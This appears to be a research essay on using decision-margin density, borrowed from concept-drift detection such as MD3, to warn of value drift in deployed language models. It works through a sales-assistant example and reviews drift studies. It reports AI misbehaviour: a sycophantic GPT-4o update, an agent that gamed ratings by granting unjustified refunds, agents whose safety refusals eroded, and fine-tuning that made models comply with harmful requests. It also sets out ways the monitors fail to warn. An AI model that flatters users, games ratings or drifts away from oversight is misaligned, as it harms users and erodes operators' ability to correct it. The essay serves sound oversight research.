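# Decision-margin monitoring as an early warning of value drift in AI systems

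## The proposal and the premises it depends on

Decision-margin monitoring is a proposed method for detecting changes in a deployed AI system's values before its behaviour changes much. Most of these systems are large language models, which companies use to screen job applicants, answer customers and recommend investments. Such a system can make the same choices for months while the balance of considerations behind them shifts, and then choose differently in some of the same cases. Under the proposal, operators would track the share of decisions that could easily have gone the other way, and treat a rise as a warning to investigate.

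Closeness could be measured using scores that the model computes internally or self-reported confidence, the certainty a system states in words or numbers when asked about its choice. Counting close calls comes from older work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) used it in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* to detect changes in incoming data. Applying it to values extends the method beyond that use, and nobody appears to have published a test of the whole scheme on a deployed language model, so the case for it rests on indirect evidence about its parts.

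### From scores to a choice

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, an adjustable setting. When τ is close to zero, the token with the highest logit is chosen almost every time. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so tokens with lower logits are chosen more often.

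Suppose the model must answer A or B. The odds between the two depend only on the logit gap, which is the logit of the chosen option minus that of its strongest rival. At temperature 1, a gap of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of the preferred answer, and a gap of 0 makes both answers equally likely. When someone tracks the gap over time, they still subtract the rival's logit from that of the originally preferred option, so a negative gap means the model's preference has flipped.

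The logit gap can also be interpreted economically. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with a single token, and treated the logit gap as a scaled difference in utility. They defined utility as expected return minus β times a measure of risk (the squared return plus the squared standard deviation), so β expresses how much the model dislikes risk. One of their sample menus offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. With those figures written as fractions, the formula favours the riskier portfolio as long as β is below about 1.67. If a model's β rose from 0.5 to 1.5, its logit gap would shrink by about 85%, but at low temperature it would keep choosing the riskier portfolio until β passed that threshold.

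Buchanan and Foster did not observe β drifting in this way, but they found that the models' ranking of options was fairly stable while the strength of their preferences was not. This instability showed up in choices only when the models were nearly indifferent between options. The models answered without reasoning first, so it is less certain that the findings apply to systems that write out long reasoning before choosing.

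### A sales assistant

Consider an assistant that sells phone contracts. A customer asks about an expensive plan, a cheaper one would suit them as well, and the assistant either mentions the cheaper plan or leaves it out. Let the logit gap in favour of mentioning it be

gap = 5 × (weight on the customer's interest − weight on revenue).

At release the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a gap of 3. Then they slide towards each other and cross.

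| Weight on customer's interest | Weight on revenue | Logit gap | Choice at near-zero temperature | Chance of mentioning the plan at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | mentions it | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | mentions it | 88% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | mentions it | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −1 | leaves it out | 27% |

At near-zero temperature, a log of choices has the same entry three times and gives no warning, while a log of gaps shows a decline from 3 to 2 to 1. At temperature 1, the choices also reflect the decline, with the assistant leaving the plan out in 5% of runs, then 12%, then 27%. But detecting that change takes many runs of the same case, and customers rarely bring the same case twice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) makes the general point that measuring only flips captures strictly less than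 measuring the whole distribution, though it adds that continuous measures depend more on which model is being measured.

In a real product, a model's preferences seem to have shifted in a similar way while its choices stayed the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. The same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. It invested in every case in both years, so a log of its yes-or-no decisions would show no change, but the amounts it invested did change. The premium for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for French names disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance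 would explain (p = 0.005), although no individual change passed the strictest test. The study measured sums in euros rather than logit gaps, and Facchini could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had replaced the model or changed how it served it.

Laboratory researchers already use signed gaps much like the assistant's. *Layer of Truth* (2025) follows models through further training on planted falsehoods and scores belief as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the false one, so a negative score means that the model favors the false answer. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) tracks the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3" while the experimenters push the model's internal state in small steps. In both cases the experimenters caused the shift themselves, whereas a monitor has to detect shifts that nobody knows about in advance.

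The proposal also has to handle thousands of different cases, each with its own margin (how far the decision is from flipping, however that is measured). It therefore fixes a band around zero in advance, say from −1 to 1, and calls any decision inside it close. Operators would watch the margin density, which is the share of all decisions in a period that are close.

### What counts as value drift

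Value drift here means a change, after deployment, in the dispositions that determine how a system weighs one consideration against another. In the example, it is a change in the two weights. The definition is neutral on whether the system has an inner life. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a broader term, "disposition drift", for any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "value drift" to shifts in a model's expressed positions during training rather than after deployment.

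A system can also have bad values from the start. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* distinguishes a model that starts out largely benign and develops dangerous motivations during deployment from one that was misaligned all along but behaved well in testing. Margin monitoring is meant to detect the first kind. Because it compares a system with its own past, it would not detect a problem in an assistant that has always put revenue first.

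Falling competence is also distinct from value drift. If the assistant stops mentioning the cheaper plan because it misreads the price list, it may still give price the same weight as before. Conversely, when Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on chosen examples), the models' stances on questions such as immigration changed quickly with no loss on standard tests of ability, so ability scores alone would not have revealed the change. In one small Llama model, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps.

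A change in the assistant's inputs can also narrow its decision margins. Sethi and Kantardzic studied concept drift, in which the data change and a fixed classifier no longer fits them. Similarly, if the assistant had to choose among a new range of contracts with nearly identical prices, more of its decisions would be close even though what it weighs had not changed.

Several things can change how a system weighs considerations after release. Kaplan lists provider updates under an unchanged name, fine-tuning by businesses, and training that feeds a model's filtered outputs back into it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and believes that together these weakened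 the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is close to a clear example of one consideration gaining weight relative to another. Offline evaluations and a small user trial had mostly looked good.

Values can also drift through changes in a system's memory, without any change to the model's parameters. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents, AI systems that act over many steps, as they learned from their own experience. After one coding agent accumulated strategies from past work, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Such a change can count as value drift because the definition concerns the whole system.

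It is unclear how common value drift is. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough modifications, and judge it probably false for current language-model agents. Their small fine-tuning experiment gave mixed results. The monitoring proposal depends only on the weaker premise that drift sometimes happens and matters when it does.

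### The argument in five premises

Set out as an argument, the proposal needs all of the following:

1. The system's values change gradually.
2. The measured margin follows those values.
3. Choices become close before many of them flip.
4. Operators can tell the resulting rise in close decisions from a rise with other causes.
5. The lead time, from the alarm to the point at which an agreed share of choices has flipped, is long enough to act.

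If the fourth premise fails, the monitor will probably raise false alarms, but if any other premise fails, it can warn too late or not at all when the system's choices flip.

The first premise is false if values change suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations and tested it every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers recorded unsafe answers rather than margins, so a gradual drift that eventually flipped the agent's answers would also fit the curve, though the logged refund makes a sudden change more likely. Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves lost safety more gradually, over 200 training steps. Even when a provider's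 training changes a model in small steps, customers receive only the finished version, so the change may look sudden to them.

Gradual drift gives early warning only if the measurement detects it. Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's place in the menu, or adding a third option worse than the other two, could change the value a model attached to that option. Such effects change the margin even when the model's values stay the same. A more serious failure is for the values to change while the margin does not. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and found that its internal state shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, while its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%. A margin taken from those answers might have stayed wide throughout. Self-reported confidence is a further worry because the parameters that produce it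 may themselves have changed.

The third premise is that drift makes more decisions close before it flips them. This fails if the change is abrupt. If every case starts with a gap of 3 and a single update reduces each gap by 5, every choice flips without ever having been close. The premise can also fail when drift is slow. A shift towards revenue narrows the gap where the customer's interest was winning and widens it where revenue was already winning. As many decisions may leave the band of close decisions as enter it, in which case flips accumulate while the margin density stays flat.

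A price war, a new kind of customer or an edited instruction could each produce the same rise as drift. Operators can keep the inputs constant by repeatedly running a probe set, a fixed list of test cases. They still need to know the noise floor, which is how much the measurement varies when the model hasn't changed. Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 audit after five weeks and found the elite-university premium almost unchanged, at 0.38 against 0.37. For three of the nine effects, however, the five-week change ranged from more than half the full-year change to about equal to it. If margin density varies that much without any change in the model, the fourth premise is false for any drift of ordinary size.

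The lead time needed depends on who has to act. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A firm that rents a model cannot roll it back itself. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Three of the four models audited in 2025 were no longer available by the same route a year later, so the firm may have no old version to return to.

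Undoing a change may also fail to undo its effects. Tallam (2026, *Layered Mutability*) edited an agent's written self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories, and then restored the original text. About two-thirds of the shift in behaviour remained. The experiment used only five test tasks, but it suggests that an alarm has to come before the memories accumulate, not just before the agent's choices flip. The speed of drift is still highly uncertain. In simulations by Clymer and colleagues, modest changes in the starting assumptions determined whether drift was too slow to matter or too fast for correction to keep up.

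## How margin-density detectors find drift in ordinary classifiers

A spam filter trained on last year's email may do badly on this year's because senders have changed their wording. Researchers have built many detectors for this problem, called concept drift. Of the methods that have been tested, detectors that use margin density are the most similar to the proposal to monitor an AI system's values.

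### Concept drift and the cost of labels

Let X stand for the features of a case, such as the words in an email, and Y for its correct label, spam or not spam. The joint probability of the two can be written as

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X)

Virtual drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases, while the correct label for any given case stays the same. A spam filter's owner might gain many business customers and so receive more invoices, but a fraudulent invoice is still spam. Real drift is a change in P(Y | X), as when people start to consider a newsletter junk after once welcoming it. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) points out that nobody can observe P(Y | X) directly in a real data stream, so analysts have to infer the change indirectly.

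Most drift detectors infer drift from the classifier's errors. The popular Drift Detection Method, for example, keeps a running error rate and signals drift when that rate climbs about three standard deviations above its lowest level. This works only if someone supplies the correct label for each case soon after the classifier classifies it. Sethi and Kantardzic calculated that, for a filter that looks for hate speech on Twitter, labelling 0.5% of an estimated 500 million daily tweets at a dollar for every 50 would cost $50,000 a day and occupy about 350 people for twelve hours.

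Other detectors avoid labels by monitoring the features themselves. One of them, which Sethi and Kantardzic tested against their own method, sorts the recent values of each feature into a histogram and uses the Hellinger distance to measure how far it differs from a histogram of older values. This detector responds to any change in the data, including changes in features that the classifier hardly uses. People then label data for no benefit after each false alarm.

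### The margin

Sethi and Kantardzic's method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), also works on unlabelled cases, but it uses only their positions relative to the classifier's decision boundary. The simplest version uses a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. It gives each case x a score, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the case's class.

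Training looks for the boundary with the widest possible strip on either side, and charges a penalty for training cases that end up inside the strip or on the wrong side. This strip is the margin. Its edges lie where the score is 1 and −1, and margin density is the share of cases between them:

MD = (number of cases with |w·x + b| ≤ 1) / (number of cases)

The score does the same job here as the logit gap does for a language model.

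Decision trees have no such score, so Sethi and Kantardzic trained 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their predictions. They counted a case as inside the margin if the averaged probabilities of the two classes differed by 0.5 or less, which means the likelier class got no more than 75%.

Drift can push cases into this region because, in many datasets, several groups of features would each be enough to classify a case. When a classifier spreads its weight across these groups and one of them changes, that group starts to count toward the other class. The classification may stay the same for a while, but the case moves closer to the decision boundary.

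A classifier that relies on only a few features lacks this protection. When Sethi and Kantardzic tried a form of logistic regression that drives most weights to zero, the detector missed the drift in a set of phishing websites. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with no detector. The method is therefore best suited to cases where only some of the features the classifier relies on have shifted.

### From a count to an alarm

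Before deployment, MD3 needs a reference level. The operator splits the labelled training data into five parts, trains on four, measures margin density and accuracy on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. The results give an average margin density, MD_ref, and its standard deviation, σ_ref, along with the same two figures for accuracy. Once the classifier is running, each new case updates a moving average:

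MD_t = λ · MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) · S_t

S_t is 1 if the case falls inside the margin and 0 if it doesn't. The constant λ equals (N − 1)/N, where N sets roughly how many recent cases matter. With N at 500, λ is 0.998, so a single case can move the average by at most 0.002. MD3 raises an alarm when

|MD_t − MD_ref| > θ · σ_ref

Sethi and Kantardzic recommend a θ between 0 and 3, and used 2.

Suppose 10% of cases normally lie in the margin and σ_ref is two percentage points, which puts the upper alarm line at 14%. If a change in the data raises the true share to 30%, the moving average crosses that line after about 110 cases. If the true share rises only to 13%, the average settles below the line, and only random fluctuation can trigger an alarm.

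After an alarm, the operator obtains correct labels for the next batch of cases. If accuracy has fallen by more than θ times its standard deviation, the operator treats the drift as confirmed, retrains the classifier on the new labels, and computes a new reference. Otherwise, the operator discards the labels and continues monitoring.

### Shifts that the count registers and shifts that it misses

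To see what margin density responds to, Sethi and Kantardzic trained classifiers on 500 artificial data points and tested them on 500 more from a changed distribution. These are the results for the support vector machine, with the Hellinger distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Shift | What happened to the data | Change in error | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
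| A0–A1 | One feature shifts and affects the boundary | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| A0–A2 | Data move away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| A0–A3 | Data move equally far, towards the boundary | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| A0–A4 | Every feature shifts at once | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| B0–B1 | A feature with no bearing on the task shifts | 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| C0–C1 | Tightly packed data leave a crowded margin | 0.41 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

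The method works best on the A0–A2 and A0–A3 shifts. Both have a Hellinger distance of 0.58, but only A0–A3 is harmful. Margin density rises by 0.42 for A0–A3 and barely changes for A0–A2. A0–A3 is also the most encouraging result for early warning, because density rises this much while error increases by only five percentage points.

The A0–A4 shift is the most worrying. Error rises by half, yet margin density changes about as much as in the harmless A0–A2 shift. The data have moved across the margin and well beyond it, on the wrong side. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice and leave them to other kinds of detector. They may be less rare in AI systems, where a single update could have the same effect, as in the earlier example of choices that flip without having been close.

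In the C0–C1 shift, the classes were tightly packed at the start, so the margin already held many samples. The drift emptied the margin while error rose by 0.41. MD3 therefore tracks the size of the change in margin density in either direction. Under the proposal to watch an AI system for a rise in close decisions, operators would miss this kind of drift unless they also investigated falls.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to early warning. They built a dataset with 20 features, the first five irrelevant, and shifted more and more of the features for one of the two classes. They compared margin density with average uncertainty, which uses every case rather than only those inside a band. Average uncertainty began to change at six shifted features, when the shift first included a relevant one. Margin density didn't change until the eleventh, when it jumped from 0 to 0.5. Error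 made the same jump at the twelfth.

Sethi and Kantardzic count this as a success for margin density, since an alarm at six features would have prompted people to label data while the classifier was still working perfectly. For early warning, though, average uncertainty did better. It changed six steps before the errors appeared, while margin density changed only one step before. Margin density ignores changes outside a fixed band, where most of the available warning appeared in this experiment. The experiment used only one artificial dataset and one kind of classifier, but it is a reason to record the whole distribution of margins, not just the number of small ones.

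### Performance on streams of data

Sethi and Kantardzic next introduced a drift halfway through each of six standard datasets. They ranked the features by how much information they carried about the label, then shuffled values among the top quarter for one class. In a separate run, they did the same with the bottom quarter, which should do little harm. They compared MD3 with a detector that had every label, the Hellinger-distance detector, and a classifier that was never updated.

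Each version of MD3 detected all six harmful drifts with one false alarm, and neither raised an alarm for the harmless drifts. The Hellinger-distance detector also detected all six harmful drifts, but it raised six false alarms in those runs and twelve in the harmless runs. With the support vector machine, margin density rose in three of the harmful drifts and fell in the other three, so the fall in C0–C1 was not peculiar to artificial data.

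They then used four security datasets in which drift occurred naturally at unknown times. The first 15% of each stream served as training data. In the table, "labels used" is the share of the remaining stream for which the detector requested labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy with no updates | Accuracy with every label | Accuracy with MD3 (support vector machine) | Labels used by MD3 | Accuracy with Hellinger distance | Labels used by Hellinger distance |
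|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% | 87.3% | 18.9% | 80.7% | 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 12.6% | 92.6% | 21.9% |
| Phishing websites | 86.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 5.3% | 92.8% | 21.3% |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 7.9% | 87.2% | 15.8% |

On average, MD3 came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy that full labelling achieved, and it needed about 89% fewer labels. Sethi and Kantardzic report that it raised 71% fewer false alarms than the Hellinger-distance detector, but the numbers are small, with two false alarms against seven across the four datasets. On the phishing data, MD3 signalled one drift where the detector with every label signalled two, and the Hellinger-distance detector was slightly more accurate than MD3.

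Two more datasets, on electricity prices and forest cover, gave similar results. On the electricity data, MD3 used labels for 13% of the stream, half as many as the method it was compared with, and both versions came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with full labelling. The width of the margin mattered little unless it was very small. When Sethi and Kantardzic narrowed the ensemble's band from 0.5 to 0.05, too few cases fell inside it and the detector missed the drift in the phishing data.

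These results are good evidence that margin density can be used instead of labels to decide when to retrain. They are weaker evidence that it gives early warning, because the experiments count an alarm as false if the labelled check finds no significant fall in accuracy. An alarm that came well before the errors would therefore count as false, and the operator would discard the labels. Something like this may have happened in the spam data, where Sethi and Kantardzic noticed that accuracy had dipped slightly at each false alarm, though not by enough to confirm drift. A monitor for value drift needs a scoring method that counts alarms as correct when they come before the damage.

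### Average uncertainty and the correct answer

Later detectors mostly replaced the count with a measure that uses every case. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) introduced Uncertainty Drift Detection. This method runs each case through a neural network many times (50 for classification), switching off a random selection of the network's units each time. It then averages the predicted probabilities and computes their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several answers. A standard algorithm called ADWIN signals drift when the average entropy differs enough between two stretches of recent cases.

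Baier and colleagues used repeated passes because they distrusted the network's ordinary output probabilities. A network can assign a high probability to one class even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. The same concern applies to the logit gap, because it comes from a single pass and determines this kind of probability.

On two artificial datasets, their detector found every real drift and raised no false alarms, while a detector that tested each feature separately raised 17 on one and 11 on the other. The method with fewer false alarms was again slower, taking an average of 133 cases to detect drift in the first dataset and 247 in the second, against 66 and 50 for the feature-based detector.

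Baier and colleagues used ten real datasets to compare strategies that all retrained the classifier the same number of times. Their own strategy did best on nine and tied for best on the tenth. With the number of retrainings equal, the advantage must have come from better timing. The method can detect drift only if the inputs change in some way, because the network's uncertainty doesn't change when only the correct answers do.

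Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, went furthest in claiming early detection. Their Prediction Uncertainty Index is the probability that a classifier withholds from the correct class:

u = 1 − (probability given to the correct class)

If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90% in every case and later only 60%, it makes no errors in either period, but u rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Lu and colleagues proved that two periods with the same error rate can have different distributions of u. They also proved that if u is sorted into bins, with all the misclassified cases in one bin of their own, two periods with matching binned distributions must have the same error rate. This follows because the share of cases in that bin is the error rate.

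The index therefore contains at least as much information as the error rate. A detector using it may not always be quicker, though, because a statistical test over many bins can need more data to detect a change confined to one of them. The main experiments don't show whether it is quicker, because they measure accuracy after retraining rather than how many cases sooner the detector found drift. When classifiers kept learning throughout the stream, the detector ranked first on accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier.

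The index also requires the correct label, so it cannot replace MD3 where labels are scarce. For value drift, however, the operator can use a probe set, treat the option the system preferred at release as the "correct" one, and compute how much probability it has lost. For the sales assistant, u would be the chance of leaving out the cheaper plan at temperature 1. A rise in u would show that the system had moved away from its earlier choice, but not whether that choice was better.

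### Tests by other researchers

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposed a rival method and compared it with MD3 on eight artificial datasets containing abrupt drifts. It reported that MD3 and a similar detector either failed to detect drift reliably or raised too many false alarms. The comparison may favor the paper's own method, but the paper also reported a dataset on which neither the label-free detectors nor its own methods could find the drift. In that dataset, the mix of cases stayed constant while the correct labels changed.

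In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Detecting Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Andre (2023) tested several margin-density detectors more harshly, running them without the labelled check or retraining. The versions with a support vector machine could find the drift in an artificial dataset that contained only one, though sometimes only after tuning to that dataset. On real weather and electricity data, the same versions raised alarms in 93% to 100% of the batches without drift. On airline data, they raised no alarms and so missed every drift.

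Small batches probably caused some of these false alarms. In one version, Andre followed the 2017 rule and estimated the normal variation in margin density from parts of the weather training data, each with about 1,200 cases. He then applied that alarm line to monthly batches of 30. If a fifth of cases normally lie in the margin, that share varies by chance by about one percentage point in a group of 1,200 and about seven in a group of 30. Most monthly batches would therefore cross a line set at two standard deviations even if nothing had changed. Yearly batches of 365 should have produced far fewer false alarms, but the rate for that version was still 100%, so batch size cannot be the whole explanation.

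Andre's explanation is that margin density loses its meaning after the first drift. The margin marks the region where the classifier had low confidence on its original data. Once the data have moved, that region may no longer be especially linked to errors, and its density can rise or fall without a change in accuracy. MD3 deals with this by retraining the classifier, which gives it a new margin and reference. Andre suggests that without retraining, margin density may give at most one useful warning.

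Gradual change is harder to detect than sudden change, which matters because the proposal assumes that values change gradually. In two of Andre's three families of artificial data, one support-vector version took about twice as long to react when the drift was spread over 20,000 cases as when it was abrupt. Iovine and colleagues tested ten error-tracking detectors on 16 datasets and found that they also generally did worse on gradual drift, because it produces no sudden change in performance. The choice of classifier also made a large difference. On one dataset with gradual drift, the Drift Detection Method had the best overall score of three detectors when it monitored one kind of classifier, and the worst when it monitored another.

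Recent benchmarks provide limited evidence about margin density because several leave out detectors like MD3. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) compared seven detectors on eleven real streams. It excluded MD3, which needs labels for training, by including only methods that need no labels at any stage. All seven detectors use only the features. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) simulated four kinds of drift in seven real streams, both abruptly and gradually. SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently outperformed the other detectors. STEPD needs labels throughout because it compares recent accuracy with past accuracy.

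Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, question whether drift detection makes sense. A detector compares two stretches of data, and its result depends on where they begin and end. In real data, usually nobody knows when drift occurred, so nobody can check the alarms. Researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it helps to update, but this favors detectors that raise many alarms, because each alarm brings fresh training data. On eleven real streams, Gower-Winter and colleagues found that an ordinary random forest, retrained at regular intervals on all past data, did better overall than simple classifiers paired with any of the four drift detectors they tried.

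That result is partly due to the strength of random forests, and none of the four detectors used margin density. But the criticism applies to much of the evidence above. Accuracy after retraining is an indirect measure of detection, and only studies that equalise the number of retrainings, as Baier and colleagues did, can separate the benefit of well-timed retraining from that of frequent retraining. Regular retraining may be a sensible alternative to detection for a spam filter, but it is less attractive for value drift, where further training may itself be the cause.

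### When the classifier itself changes

In all of these methods, the data change while the classifier stays fixed between retrainings, whereas in value drift the system changes while the cases it decides, those in a probe set, stay the same.

A linear classifier's score, w·x + b, can fall from 3 to 1 because the case x has changed or because the weights w have, and margin density registers both in the same way. In one respect, value drift should be easier to detect than ordinary drift. Label-free detectors fail when the correct answers change but the cases don't, because a fixed classifier gives the same cases the same scores as before. If the system's own weighting changes, its scores on those cases can change too, and a probe set can reveal this without new labels.

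Margin density depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, which is constant while the classifier is fixed but can change when it is updated. Suppose an update doubled every weight in a support vector machine, along with the constant b. Every score would double but keep its sign, so the classifier would make the same choices and trade one feature against another exactly as before. Yet margin density measured with the old band of −1 to 1 would fall. Halving them instead would move more cases into the band, again without changing the choices or the trade-offs.

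The labelled check is also harder to apply to value drift. MD3 can confirm its alarms independently because people can usually agree on whether an email is spam. Whether the sales assistant should have mentioned the cheaper plan depends on how much weight the customer's interest deserves, which is what may have drifted. MD3 also computes a new reference level each time the classifier is retrained, so it never has to compare one classifier's margins with another's. A monitor for value drift would have to keep the old reference level and make that comparison after every change to the system.

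## When close decisions multiply before choices flip, and when they do not

The third premise is that drift will make many decisions close before it flips many of them. Whether this is true depends mainly on where the logit gaps lie when drift begins and how they move. Nobody appears to have published the full set of a deployed model's gaps before and after its values changed, so the figures below are for an invented sales assistant.

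### A common shift towards zero

Suppose the sales assistant serves thousands of customers. For each one, the gap is the logit of mentioning the cheaper plan minus the logit of leaving it out, so the assistant mentions the plan when the gap is positive. At release, the gaps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. As the assistant gives more weight to revenue, every gap falls by the same amount, so the mean falls but the curve keeps its shape. A decision is close if its gap is between −1 and 1.

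| Mean gap | Margin density | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2.27% | 0.135% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 47.7% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 68.3% | 50% |
| −2 | 15.7% | 97.7% |

"Share flipped" here means the share of gaps below zero, which includes the 0.003% that started there.

As the mean falls from 4 to 3, margin density rises about 17-fold, while only 0.13% of choices flip. In a probe set of 1,000 such cases, the number of close decisions would rise from about one to about 23, and roughly one choice would flip. At a mean of 2, the set would contain about 157 close decisions and 23 flips. The third premise is true in this example.

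The band gives warning because its unflipped half, the decisions with gaps between 0 and 1, contains the next choices to flip. If every gap falls by one more unit, exactly these decisions drop below zero. At a mean of 3, they make up 2.14% of all decisions, so the share flipped rises by 2.14 percentage points as the mean falls to 2. The two figures would match for any distribution of gaps, as long as all the gaps fall equally. A band from −2 to 2 would contain the choices that a two-unit shift will flip, so widening the band gives earlier notice.

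Research on compressed models supports part of this picture. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and it disturbs the logits slightly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. For small disturbances, Felicio derives the approximation

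share flipped ≈ ρ(0) × (average size of the change in gap) / 2

where ρ(0) is the share of decisions per unit of gap right at the boundary. The division by two reflects the fact that compression pushed small gaps down about as often as up, and only a downward push can flip a choice. If every gap moved down, as the assistant's do, the same average movement would flip about twice as many choices.

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) gave models the same information in differently arranged tables. Some of the models were decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. For these, a calculation using only the original margins predicted how often choices would flip, matching the observed rates in each tenth of the decisions. With one exception, no more than about 5% of a decision model's most confident quarter of decisions changed under any of the rearrangements.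 Among all the decisions that classified a table row, about a third did.

Neither study changed a model's values. They show that small disturbances first flip the decisions with margins nearest zero, but not that value drift would gradually shrink the margins of other decisions toward zero.

The warning also weakens as the gaps spread out. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1 and the mean falls from 4 to 3, margin density rises from 6.1% to 13.6%, and the share of negative gaps rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. Density roughly doubles while the share of negative gaps nearly triples, so counting close decisions has little advantage over counting flips.

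### How much time a warning gives

When all the gaps fall together at a steady rate, the lead time is the distance they still have to travel divided by their speed:

lead time = (mean gap at the alarm − mean gap at the limit) / (fall in the mean gap per week)

The limit is the mean gap at which the agreed share of choices has flipped. Suppose the operators agree on 5%, which the assistant reaches at a mean of 1.64. If the alarm sounds at a margin density of 2.27%, when the mean is 3, the mean can fall another 1.36 units before it reaches the limit. That gives the operators almost 14 weeks if the mean falls by 0.1 units a week, but less than ten days if it falls by one unit a week.

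A noisy measurement reduces the lead time because the alarm line has to be higher. If density varies enough in normal use that the operators set the line at 15.7%, the gaps have only 0.36 units left to fall after the alarm, which takes less than four weeks even at the slower rate. A line at 47.7% would be useless because more than 5% of choices would have flipped before density reached it.

Operators could also use the readings to estimate the speed of the drift. If density rose from 0.135% to 2.27% in four weeks, the mean fell by one unit, and at that pace it would reach the limit in a little over five more weeks. This estimate assumes the bell curve and a steady pace. With monthly checks, most of those five weeks could pass before anyone saw the reading.

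A single fine-tuning run can also change a model's behaviour drastically. *GradShield* (2026), which presents a way to filter harmful examples out of fine-tuning data, reports a test in which a Llama model was fine-tuned without a filter on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 4% to 98%. Operators who checked the model only before and after such a run would get no warning during it.

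### When many decisions start out close

Suppose instead that the assistant's customers vary so much that its gaps are spread evenly from −5 to 5. It already leaves out the cheaper plan in half the cases, and 20% of its decisions are close. If every gap falls by 1, the range becomes −6 to 4. Ten percent of choices flip, but margin density stays at 20% because as many decisions enter the band from above as leave it from below. After a total fall of 4, 40% of choices have flipped and margin density is still 20%.

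The unflipped half of the band contained the next 10% of choices to flip. The operators missed the drift because they were waiting for margin density to rise, and it had been high from the start. In such a system, an alarm that depends on an increase will never go off, but the level of density still indicates how exposed the choices are to drift.

Real gaps may be even less favourable. In every combination of model and text for which Felicio analysed the margins, gaps between the two most likely tokens were most common near zero and became rarer further out. If the assistant's gaps were similarly concentrated around zero, thinning out exponentially on both sides with an average distance of 5, a fall of one unit would flip 9% of choices while margin density fell from 18% to 16.5%. However, Felicio's gaps come from running text, where the two most likely tokens are often two wordings of the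 same thing. Choices that involve values could be more clear-cut.

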